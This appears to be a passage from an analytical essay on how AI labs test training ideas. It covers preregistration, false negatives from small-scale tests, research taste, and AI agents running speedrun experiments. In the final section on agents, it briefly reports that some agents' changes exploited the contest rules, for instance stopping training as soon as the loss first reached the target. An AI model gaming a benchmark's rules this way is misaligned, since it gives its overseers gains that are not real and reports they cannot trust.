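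Another objection is that researchers can look at the data first and register only the hypothesis that survives. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing prevents outright fraud, though openness makes it harder. Søgaard and colleagues add that a clinical trial has a clear deadline for registration, when the first patient is assigned to a treatment, but most NLP research reuses old datasets and has no such deadline.

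A prediction about a target run can't be influenced by the run's results if it is written down before launch, because those results don't exist yet. Small runs are easier to peek at, since a team can try an idea without telling anyone and register the test only if it looks promising. A lab can guard against this by keeping records of every job on its cluster, including the failures.

The two papers also disagree about negative results. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think the main advantage of registered reports is that failures get published as readily as successes. The skeptic in the dialogue says it is reasonable that few failures are published, because one good result shows that a method can help, but showing that it never helps would require trying every model and dataset. Registration could even make published failures rarer if researchers start choosing hypotheses that are almost sure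 to succeed.

A lab only needs to know whether a change helps its recipe at a given size, and showing clearly that it doesn't is about as easy as showing clearly that it does. But it would be a mistake to record a negative result as "optimizer B doesn't work" and never try the optimizer again with other settings.

The argument about credit matters less inside a company. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expect registration to protect researchers from rivals who rush to publish the same idea, since a time stamp shows who had it first. Søgaard and colleagues fear a race to register, in which one person claims an idea with little effort, a second person drops it, and nobody replicates the work.

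They also worry that people who have publicly predicted success will defend the prediction and interpret the results to suit it. That could easily happen in a lab, which is another reason to let someone else apply the rule. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that registration adds little work to a project, while the skeptic expects the forms to grow longer every year. An hour spent writing one page is a small addition to a run that costs half a million dollars. For a $600 ablation, a line in the experiment log is probably enough.

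The most serious objection is that registration makes researchers less willing to take risks. The skeptic in the dialogue argues that wrong results in most NLP experiments do little harm because somebody soon corrects them, so rules that prevent false positives may do more harm by preventing discoveries than good by preventing errors. Søgaard and colleagues would therefore require registration only where mistakes have serious consequences. They suggest that training very large language models might qualify, because others can't easily repeat it and a failed run wastes so many resources. The two sides therefore nearly agree about target runs.

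A written rule isn't necessarily cautious, because a lab can register a low pass mark as easily as a high one. A public forecast, however, gives the team a reason to choose a predictable design, because it would like the forecast to come true. Dial writes that registering a forecast is meaningful only if the team launches with an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. For the 535-billion-parameter model, a design that differed greatly from the two earlier runs had to offer a larger advantage to justify the risk.

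The team had other reasons to be careful, including a December deadline and its first big increase in scale. But a lab that rewards people for accurate forecasts may well end up with recipes that are easy to forecast. It could instead reward prediction intervals that contain the result at their stated rate, and let an unusual design go ahead even if its interval is wide.

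## Good ideas that small tests reject

A lab that registers its predictions can count its false positives, because every idea that passes the small test gets a target run, where the bad ones fail. Target runs don't reveal false negatives, because nobody trains a rejected idea at full size.

The known cases come from people who retried an idea that had looked unpromising, using a larger scale or better settings. These cases show how a small test can go wrong, but not how often, because they don't include ideas that nobody retried.

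### When the ranking changes with size

Crossovers have the longest history. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes, on the same text and for the same number of steps. The table gives the scores of three of them on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search, and the gated version uses the family of layers that includes SwiGLU.

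| Parameters in the standard version | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| 223 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| 738 million | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The standard transformer comes last at the two smallest sizes, although some of the gaps are tiny. A lab that tested only it and the Evolved Transformer, and only at those sizes, would have picked the Evolved Transformer, which trails the standard transformer by 3.2 points at the largest size.

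The gated version scored badly at 738 million parameters but best of the three at 2.9 billion. Its pretraining loss at 738 million was slightly lower than the standard transformer's, so the low score may have come from a bad fine-tuning run. A test at that size would still have rejected it. Larger runs can also be faulty. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled their largest mixture-of-experts model badly, which could make a good design look as if it stops improving with size.

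*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, an image recognition model that cuts a picture into patches and treats them like words. Convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, have a built-in assumption that neighboring pixels belong together, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. Vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks when pretrained on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, but overtook them when pretrained on enough data.

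The researchers then used parts of a much larger collection. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed, but with 90 million the transformer did better. On the full 303 million, vision transformers reached the same accuracy as convolutional networks with a quarter to half of the compute.

With as little training data as ImageNet provides, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters did worse than one with 86 million, so testing larger models on ImageNet would not have shown that the idea was good. A lab therefore has to consider what will change besides model size between the small test and the target run.

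The best optimizer can depend on the batch size, the amount of data processed before each update. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), Muon beat another optimizer, Shampoo, by 0.0035 at a batch size of 512K but lost to it by 0.0037 at 2M. These leads are small, but a lab that tests with small batches and trains with large ones could pick the wrong optimizer. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends testing on a grid of model sizes and tokens per parameter, because an optimizer can do well as one increases and badly as the other does.

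### When only large models benefit

Instruction tuning would have failed a test on an 8-billion-parameter model in 2021. The method is to fine-tune a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for new tasks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports results with about 40 training tasks and five model sizes. On kinds of task not seen in training, the tuning helped models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. The paper suggests that learning the training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity.

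Running more seeds at 8 billion parameters would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer. But the threshold may have depended on the training recipe as well as model size. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned a family of smaller models on up to 1,836 tasks. At every size except the smallest, scores on unseen tests rose as they added tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% on MMLU when tuned on the new collection, compared with 41.4% when tuned on the 2021 one.

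The base models differed from those of 2021, so this isn't a clean retest. Still, a lab that had concluded the idea works only above 8 billion parameters would probably have missed a good way to improve its small models.

### Bad settings and bugs

The most damaging known case of this kind is the 2020 advice to put most extra compute into larger models rather than more data, which came from small runs with unsuitable settings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this rule was about as efficient as its 2022 replacement at the scale of the original experiments, but fell further behind as compute grew. At 2023 levels of compute, switching to the new rule improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers followed the old rule before 2022 and the new one after.

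New ideas are more exposed to bad settings than the baseline, which has usually had years of tuning. Lourie and colleagues estimate that after $M$ random tries, the expected gap to the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to

$$M^{-2/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly how many directions of adjustment matter near the best settings. If $\gamma$ is 4, a lab that tries four times as many settings only halves the gap. If $\gamma$ is 1, the same effort cuts the gap to a sixteenth. In their experiments, $\gamma$ fell towards 1 as models grew, so a new idea pays the largest penalty for too little tuning in the smallest test.

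One suggested check for bugs is whether a candidate's best losses at several sizes follow a scaling law. If they don't, something is probably wrong with its settings, model or code, and the lab should repair the test before rejecting the idea.

### Gains too small for the test

Suppose a lab trains $n$ models with a new idea and $n$ without it, and passes the idea only if the improvement is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided). If the true gain is $\Delta$ and the seed noise has a known standard deviation of $\sigma$, the idea passes with probability

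$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} - 1.96\right).$$

The table applies this to a gain of one standard deviation of seed noise. The last column is for a lab that picks whichever version has the better average.

| Runs of each version | Passes at the 5% level | Has the better average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 76% |
| 3 | 23% | 89% |
| 10 | 61% | 99% |
| 16 | 81% | 99.8% |

With one run of each version, a lab that requires a statistically significant improvement rejects about nine in ten such ideas. If it instead picks the version with the better average, it keeps three quarters of them but also accepts half of all useless ideas. That may be acceptable when the next test takes little compute.

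In practice the significance test is weaker, because the lab usually has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. With a standard t-test, the chance drops to about 16% for three runs and 56% for ten. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds for such tests, and warns that the calculated error rates can be wrong when the results don't meet the test's assumptions.

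Reinforcement learning is especially noisy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. With that much noise, a lab would need 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, and about 99 to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point gain. With three runs of each, it would detect the 2-point gain about 7% of the time.

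Noise can also make identical methods look different. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds, split into two groups of five. A test across the training curves found a difference between the groups with a p-value of 0.0016.

A gain that is hard to see in a small model can matter in a large one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both normal text and copies with some words hidden. Averaged over five seeds, this lowered the loss by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. If the seed noise were 0.003, as in the earlier invented examples, a comparison of one run of each version at the smallest size would pass the 5% test only 29% of the time.

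Looking at the trend could have made things worse. The losses listed for 141 million parameters differ by only 0.003, so a lab that tested the two smallest sizes might have seen the gain halve and dropped the idea. (The method takes extra compute at every step, so it mainly suits developers who are short of text.)

Xu and colleagues found an improvement in every pair of runs with the same seed, at every size. Matching seeds takes no extra compute and removes the noise the two runs share. If matched runs have a correlation of 0.5, matching reduces noise in the comparison as much as doubling the number of runs.

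### Diffusion language models get a second look

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts from hidden tokens and fills in several at a time, so it can generate text faster. Late in 2024, a widely cited study found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, which made training one from scratch look impractical.

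That result came from training on fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models do better than autoregressive ones when both train repeatedly on the same limited text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 96 billion tokens in total. Diffusion overtook the autoregressive model when only 0.5 to 1.5 billion of those tokens were unique, and did so earlier in larger models. Tests on fresh text seemed to have rejected a good idea.

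But the autoregressive models in such comparisons had been trained with settings that suit fresh text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) concludes that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion models when trained with dropout and weight decay. Xu and colleagues then tested much stronger weight decay on models with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million unique tokens.

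| Model | Loss with the usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

A lab using the usual weight decay would have rejected the autoregressive model because its loss was 0.28 higher than the diffusion model's. The best weight decay was 16 times higher, and with it the autoregressive model was slightly ahead, by 0.06. That lead may not be real, because the diffusion model's figure is an upper limit on its loss. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to the autoregressive models helped but didn't close the gap, which doesn't rule out other remedies.

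The original factor of 16 has also shrunk. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* and first got a similar factor, 17.8. But the usual score for diffusion models averages over filling in the tokens in random orders, and the models never use those orders in practice. When the researchers scored the same models in the order the models do use, the factor fell to 12.8.

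Newer designs that process text in blocks reduced it to 7.8 with 32-token blocks and 3.0 with 4-token blocks. Very small blocks make the model more like an autoregressive one, so they probably reduce its speed.

The early rejection was too harsh, but partly right. A lab that has plenty of fresh text and wants the lowest loss for its compute should still choose an autoregressive model. A lab that cares about fast generation now has to weigh that speed against needing roughly 3 to 8 times as much compute.

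Retesting the claim took about 136,000 GPU hours. That is half as many as SmolLM3's main run used, though on newer chips, so few rejected ideas will ever be retested with that much compute.

König and colleagues point to methods that save time by estimating a benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. These estimates fail for the most capable models, so a lab that relies on them could overlook its best candidate.

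### Auditing the rejects

A lab has to run some of the ideas its gate rejects to learn how many of them are good. In the 100-idea example, the gate rejects 74 ideas, of which 2 are good, or one in 37. A lab that runs random rejects at full size would therefore use about 3,700 units for each good idea it finds, compared with 2,700 units for the whole gated program.

Auditing only a few rejected ideas gives almost no information about how many were good. If ten randomly chosen rejects all fail, as many as 26% of rejects could still be good, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Among 74 rejects, that would mean 19 good ideas lost.

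If noise causes most of the errors, the good ideas that the test rejects will score just below the pass mark. In the version of the example where every idea gets a score, the top 26 include 8 of the 10 good ideas and the top 50 include about 9.6. The 24 ideas just below the pass mark therefore contain about 1.6 good ones, or one in 15, compared with one in 125 among the bottom 50.

A lab can run a larger share of the near misses than of the other rejects and still estimate the overall rate, as long as every reject has a known chance of getting a run. For example, it could run a quarter of the near misses and a twentieth of the others, then count each good idea it finds among the near misses as 4 lost ideas and each one among the others as 20.

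Controlled suites such as *DataDecide* train every candidate at both the small and the large size, so they don't need to sample. Decision accuracy then includes false negatives, because choosing the wrong recipe from a pair means rejecting the right one. But a suite covers only the kinds of change its designers included, and a lab can't build one for every kind of idea.

For most labs, the practical way to audit rejected ideas is to retest them at an intermediate size. Suppose a larger test takes 10 units and correctly judges about 90% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones. Testing all 74 rejects takes 740 units, and about 9 ideas pass, of which 1.8 are good on average. Full runs of those 9 bring the total to 1,640 units, or about 900 for each good idea recovered.

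The larger test will probably share some of the small test's errors. If it identifies only half of the good ideas that the small test rejected, each success takes about 1,560 units, still less than half as many as with random full runs. This kind of audit can't detect a crossover that comes later. The gated transformer's result at 738 million parameters is also a good reason not to rely on one run.

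### Reducing false negatives

The best remedy depends on why the gate is losing good ideas. The costs below are for the 100-idea example.

| Remedy | What it mainly recovers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the top 50 ideas instead of the top 26 | Small gains hidden by noise | 2,400 units for 1.6 more successes |
| Retest the rejects at ten times the compute and look at the trend | Crossovers | 740 units, plus full runs of those that pass |
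| Repeat the small test after a fix | Ideas with bad settings or bugs | 1 unit per idea, plus the tuning |
| Reserve a tenth of the budget for rejects | Effects that appear only in large models | 270 units, enough for two full runs |

Lowering the pass mark is the simplest change, but the gains soon become too small to justify the extra runs. Running the bottom 50 ideas as well would use another 5,000 units and produce only 0.4 more successes on average.

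Judging by trend takes more seeds because the change in the gap between two methods from one size to another has twice the variance of the gap at one size. A lab therefore needs twice as many runs at each size to detect a change as small as the gap it could detect at one size. A large change, like the one in the first pair of invented loss curves, would still be clear from one run of each method at each size if the seed noise were 0.003.

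Teams can revisit a rejected idea only if someone recorded why it failed. A note such as "lost by 0.02 at 100 million parameters, four learning rates tried" lets a later team see what to change, while "didn't work" doesn't.

A lab that reserves two full runs for rejected ideas will rarely find a success if it picks the ideas at random. It makes more sense to use the runs on ideas that someone expects to work only at full size, because no smaller test can show whether they work.

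### How many rejected ideas are really bad

Most rejected ideas do seem to deserve rejection. Few of the transformer changes that Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues retested gave a clear improvement. In the example, 72 of the 74 rejected ideas are bad, even though the test rejects a fifth of the good ones.

Results from Gundlach and colleagues also give some support to small tests. Most of the changes they tested on small models reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and a transformer with several of these changes improved with scale at about the same rate as one without them. A fair small test should therefore give a roughly accurate estimate of how much such changes help.

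By one estimate, two changes account for 88% of the progress that could be reconstructed up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was a better balance of model size and data, and the other was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. These experiments used transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 rely on long extrapolations.

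A small test would have easily passed the transformer, but it would have shown almost no gain from a better balance of model size and training data. If small tests often miss the most valuable ideas, the number of good ideas rejected understates the value lost. The break-even value of 3,650 units is based on the assumption that rejected ideas are worth as much as those that pass.

Anyone whose idea fails a small test can claim that it needs more scale. A lab can ask for a reason, as there was for vision transformers, and for a prediction at the next size up. If the idea trails by 0.05 and its supporters expect it to catch up at 60 times the compute, they should predict a deficit of about 0.02 at ten times the compute. If the deficit is still 0.05 there, the lab can drop the idea.

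## How cheap tests shape what researchers choose to try

As researchers learn which kinds of idea pass small tests, they start to drop some ideas they expect to fail and propose others instead. The dropped ideas never reach the lab's log, so the lab can't return to them later as it can with ideas that were tested and failed.

### Learning research taste

*Research taste* is the ability to choose ideas and experiments that turn out to be worth doing. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that taste is hard to develop because a real test of an idea often takes months. A researcher therefore gets only a few results a year to learn from. Olah suggests five ways to get faster feedback:

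- Write a list of ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
- When somebody else tries an idea you also had, compare the results with what you expected.
- Ask other researchers how they choose their problems.
- Read the history of science to find out why some people worked on important questions that others ignored.
- Ask where your own taste, and your community's, has been wrong in the last few years.

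Olah expects this feedback to be worse than a real result but far more plentiful. The problem resembles training a network on very little data. More examples help, and so does learning more from each one, for instance by writing down a prediction and later working out why it was wrong. Feedback on an experiment's design arrives within hours or days, while feedback on the choice of a topic can take a year, so people will tend to become good at designing tests well before they become good at choosing what to test.

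A team can do hundreds of small training runs a year, but researchers mainly learn from them which ideas do well in small runs. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.7 with the result of the expensive target run, and fast early learning has a correlation of 0.5 with the test result and −0.1 with the target result. These numbers are invented but compatible with one another. After 200 small runs, the 95% interval for the correlation between early speed and the test result is 0.39 to 0.60, so the researcher will be sure that early speed is a good sign. Ten target runs would typically give an interval of −0.69 to 0.57 for the correlation between early speed and the target result, which is too wide to correct the mistake.

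Mentors' ratings have a similar weakness. *TASTE* found that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so someone who practices on one mentor's ratings may mostly learn to predict that mentor. Christian Szegedy, another AI researcher, told Olah that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias.

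Most claims about learning research taste are personal testimony. Researchers have measured how well people and models forecast results at one point in time, but those tests don't show whether anyone improves with practice. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Neither felt that finding improvements took less time with experience. Their intuition and tools had improved, but the remaining ideas had become harder to find. A lab could measure taste by scoring each researcher's dated predictions over several years, adjusting for their difficulty.

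### Which ideas a gate favors

Suppose researchers can propose two kinds of idea, each with a one-in-ten chance of working in a target run. Ideas of the first kind, when they work, also help small models, so the usual cheap test passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Ideas of the second kind help only large models, so the test passes 20% of them whether they are good or bad.

| | Benefit shows in small models | Benefit only in large models |
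|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 proposals | 8 | 2 |
| Share of passed ideas that work | 31% | 10% |

A researcher whose standing depends on successes does four times as well by proposing ideas whose benefits appear early, and also looks more reliable. After a few years, hardly anyone will propose ideas that take longer to show a benefit. The lab can't discover this by auditing the ideas it rejected, because the missing ideas were never proposed.

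In *Efficiency, Fat Ideas, and False Negatives* (2022), Ben Reinhardt, who runs the research organization Speculative Technologies, describes the same effect across science and technology. He calls an idea "lean" if people can assess it with few resources and "fat" if assessing it takes a lot. The reusable rocket was lean because a spreadsheet and sound assumptions were enough to show that success would be valuable, even though landing it was very hard. The study of gila monster venom that eventually led to GLP-1 drugs was fat. A funder who wants the most value per dollar will drop ideas quickly and accept a thousand false negatives to avoid one expensive false positive. Reinhardt argues that this also changes which ideas people choose to pursue.

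Researchers are under pressure to favor ideas that take few resources to test, even when ideas that need larger tests have the same expected return. Suppose a small idea takes 1 unit of resources to test and yields 1,000 units of value if it works, while a large idea takes 100 and yields 100,000. Each has a 1% chance of working, so both return an average of 10 units of value per unit of resources. A researcher with 100 units of resources a year can test 100 small ideas, with a 63% chance of at least one success, or one large idea, with a 1% chance. If the lab judges researchers every year, testing small ideas is the sensible choice. But a lab with 100 such researchers would have the same 63% chance of at least one success if each tested a different large idea. The lab can take that risk for them, provided it doesn't punish the 99 or so who will probably fail.

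An AI idea can be expensive to test for reasons other than model size. One that needs new infrastructure may look slow until engineers have spent months on it. In 2020 Sara Hooker described a related effect, the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. In a small example of this, Microsoft AI chose an expert layout by training time instead of the number of operations. If every company chooses this way, nobody will build the software that other designs need.

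Ideas that require several changes at once also do badly, because ablations usually change one thing at a time. If two changes each raise the loss by 0.01 alone but lower it by 0.03 together, a lab that tests them separately will reject both. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 candidate changes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A researcher who expects two changes to work together should say so and submit them as one candidate.

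The choice of measure can also put an idea at a disadvantage. Diffusion language models, for example, did poorly when compared by loss at equal compute, which does not measure speed, their main attraction.

Testing ideas on MNIST, a small set of images of handwritten digits, can help researchers decide what to try first, as long as they don't treat a failure as proof that the idea is bad. Dropout, the Adam optimizer and generative adversarial networks (GANs, which train one network to produce images that another can't tell from real ones) all had early experiments on MNIST, and a researcher can try dozens of variants in an afternoon. But requiring every idea to work on MNIST before anyone tries it on a language model would be too strict. Language models rely on patterns in text that have no counterpart in pictures of digits, and nobody could have tested instruction tuning on MNIST at all.

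### What researchers say about small experiments

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined a company with abundant AI labor and estimated how much experiments would speed up if they always ran at the smallest useful scale. One said 5%, another said 15% to 20%, and a third said tenfold. The other two gave no figure but expected a large gain. These are guesses about a hypothetical company, but the researchers disagreed widely about how far small experiments can replace large ones.

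The researchers agreed that small runs were already standard practice. One warned that some methods work only at larger scale, such as GANs and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3. GANs are an odd example, since they had early results on MNIST, a small dataset. Perhaps an idea can work in a small test and still not beat the alternatives.

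For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their daily work. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that this takes little time compared with writing and debugging code. One said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. If planning typically takes so little time, a lab could double the time it spends on choosing ideas without slowing its projects much.

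In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a shorter account of the same study, one participant describes frontier research as partly a search for training methods that have never worked on small models but now work on large ones. Someone who has trained only small models has no direct experience with such methods and will find it hard to develop research taste for them.

What limits researchers seems to depend on the size of their experiments. Most of Forethought's interviewees, who came from large companies, said the main limit on progress was how long experiments take to run. One of the speedrun contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two contributors had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for their combined 25 records, or around $300 a record. They estimated that six of the records took an average of 24 hours of work each,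 which comes to $3,600 of labor per record at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

An academic or hobbyist with a similar budget has good reason to work on ideas that show a gain in a small model. That leaves ideas that need scale to a few companies, whose own small-scale tests may also discourage researchers from trying them. The interviews are weak evidence for this division of labor, because neither study was designed to compare companies with universities, and only two of Owen's eight participants were graduate students.

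### Conviction against early data

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on GPT-3, argued for trusting ideas over early data in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain in an idea. The more of these qualities it has, the more confident a researcher can be in what he calls a "top-down belief" that something like it has to work. This belief keeps the researcher going when experiments disagree. Sutskever says that researchers who always trust the data may give up on a correct idea because of a bug they don't know about.

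The bug argument can be put in numbers. If a gate passes a share $s$ of good ideas and $f$ of bad ones, a failed test changes the odds that an idea is good by

$$\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}} = \frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

For the 80% gate, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. If half of all first implementations contain a bug that makes the idea fail regardless of its merits, the gate passes only 40% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, and the ratio rises to 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

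| Belief that the idea is good | After a failed test without bugs | After a failed test, if half of implementations have bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 86% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 3% | 7% |

A researcher who is rightly 90% sure of an idea should keep debugging after a failure, especially if the code is new. Repeating the test with the same code adds little evidence, because any bug in it will make the test fail again.

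All of this depends on the researcher's 90% confidence being accurate. If only 30% of the ideas that a researcher felt 90% sure about have worked, the lab should start from 30%, and one failed test with bug-prone code lowers that to about 22%. Sutskever has an exceptional record, but the interview is testimony from someone whose convictions turned out to be right, and researchers who held just as firmly to bad ideas rarely get asked about their taste.

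Microsoft AI does nearly the opposite and promotes changes based on their efficiency gains on its scaling ladder. Under this rule, senior people need the same evidence for their favorite ideas as anyone else. A lab with dozens of researchers who are all sure of their ideas needs a better way to choose between them than confidence alone.

Conviction is a good reason to repair a test and run it again, and the lab can then use the ladder to decide whether the idea goes into the recipe. The two approaches conflict only when an idea's supporters expect no benefit at any size the lab can afford to test. The lab then has to judge the argument itself, and a record of how often the person making it has been right would be most useful here.

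### Agents that run the experiments

Since early 2026, AI agents have made small experiments much easier to run. In March, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let a coding agent work on the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026). When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

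*The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports that the gains carried over from 12-layer models to 24-layer ones. The agent had noticed a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and embeddings that lacked regularization. It also widened an attention window and improved the starting weights and optimizer settings. These changes are mostly repairs and tuning that people had overlooked in code they knew well. The transfer is real evidence for such tests, but gains that survive a doubling of depth are only weak evidence about a run with a thousand times the compute.

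*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect. For two weeks, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex worked on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents completed about 10,000 runs of a 124-million-parameter model in 14,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the GPU hours used in SmolLM3's main run. Their best result reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

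In one phase, the agents had to show that each idea was new before they could test it, and they found no improvement. In the other phases, they combined and tuned published methods, and they needed new human records to keep improving. This version of the contest counts steps and ignores how long each step takes, so a slow optimizer is not penalized. Prime Intellect leaves open whether many such contests at different compute budgets could lead to a good recipe for a very large model.

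The agents also made mistakes that careful researchers try to avoid. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and Prime Intellect suspects they dropped some promising methods as a result. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Both agents kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Removing components from Claude Code's best recipe and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

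METR tested six models as agents on the main speedrun, which measures time, and spent up to $10,000 on each. All six seemed to make progress. When METR reran each solution more than 40 times, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 0.9% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% from GPT-5.5. METR very roughly estimates that each 1% gain costs $2,500 in human labor, so people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

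GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. If none of them had any real effect and each had run once, the best would still have looked about 3.1 standard deviations of seed noise better than the baseline by chance. Rerunning the winners with new seeds is therefore much more important for an agent that tries hundreds of ideas than for a person who tries five.

Some of the agents' changes also exploited the rules of the contest, such as stopping training as soon as the loss first reached the target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and considered it less useful for other models. This is an expert's opinion, and nobody tested it by trying the changes on larger models. The limits may be temporary, because the models that METR and Prime Intellect used are older than those that did best at predicting experiments.

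An earlier study by METR (2026) sorted 77 speedrun records by how original they were, with help from Claude Code. Together, the records had made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderately difficult changes accounted for a factor of about 21, or almost 90% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The four records that credited an AI agent were all shallow or moderate, but so were many recent human ones, and four is too few for a comparison. The best-known contribution to spread from the speedrun to much larger models, however, was Muon, which the study classed as a breakthrough. A lab that judged ideas only by their speed-up in the speedrun could easily undervalue one that, like Muon, is also useful in much larger models.

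Automation may also lead researchers to favour small experiments even more. Suppose a test takes 16 hours of programming at $150 an hour, plus $600 of computing for a small run or $60,000 for one a hundred times larger. The large test then costs $62,400, as much as about 21 small ones at $3,000 each. If agents cut the programming cost by 90%, both tests become cheaper, but the large one, at $60,240, costs as much as about 72 small ones at $840 each. A researcher who runs it therefore gives up more than three times as many small tests as before.

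Too many proposals also cause a problem at the gate. In the usual example, 100 ideas, 10 of them good, yield 8 successes and use 2,700 units. If an agent adds 900 bad ideas, the same gate passes 180 of them, and the lab uses 21,600 units to get the same 8 successes. The lab will have to raise the pass mark or add a second, larger test after the gate. If it raises the pass mark, ideas that show only a slight benefit at small scale will be among the first it rejects, including some that would have helped most in a large model.
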